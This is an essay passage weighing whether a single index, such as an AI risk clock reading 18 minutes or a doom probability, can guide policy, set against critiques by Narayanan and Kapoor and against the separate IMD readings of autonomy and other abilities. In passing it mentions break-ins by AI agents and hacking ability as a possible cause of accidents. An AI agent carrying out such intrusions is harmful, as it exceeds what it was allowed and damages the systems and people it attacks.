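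Some critics doubt that any one number can describe the risk from AI. Bremmer (2026), in *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, stresses that estimates of doom depend on who gives them and when. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can normally justify a probability with similar past events or a well-tested theory. They argue that neither exists for human extinction by AI, so the numbers are feelings presented as measurements. Both later contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which may be one reason it gives so few probabilities of catastrophe.

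Their argument is strong against a figure such as "10% by 2036", and stronger still against a clock, which doesn't state a probability. It is much weaker against forecasts of events that happen often enough for the forecasts to be scored, such as break-ins by AI agents.

Bengio and colleagues call AI's abilities "jagged" because the same system can excel at a difficult task and fail at an easy one. In practice, an average would also hide the strongest abilities, and one dangerous ability, such as hacking, may be enough to cause an accident. IMD already assesses sophistication, autonomy and the ability to act in the physical world separately before combining them. An official would learn more from those three readings than from the single figure of 18 minutes. In July 2026 they might have shown a sharp rise in autonomy that had nothing to do with robots, which take up a good part of the March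 statement.

The argument for a single index is that people notice it. Holz welcomed that the world had finally begun to discuss the risks of AI, and a clock probably does more for that discussion than a long scientific report. But a clock setting can't help ministers and regulators decide which model to hold back or for how long.
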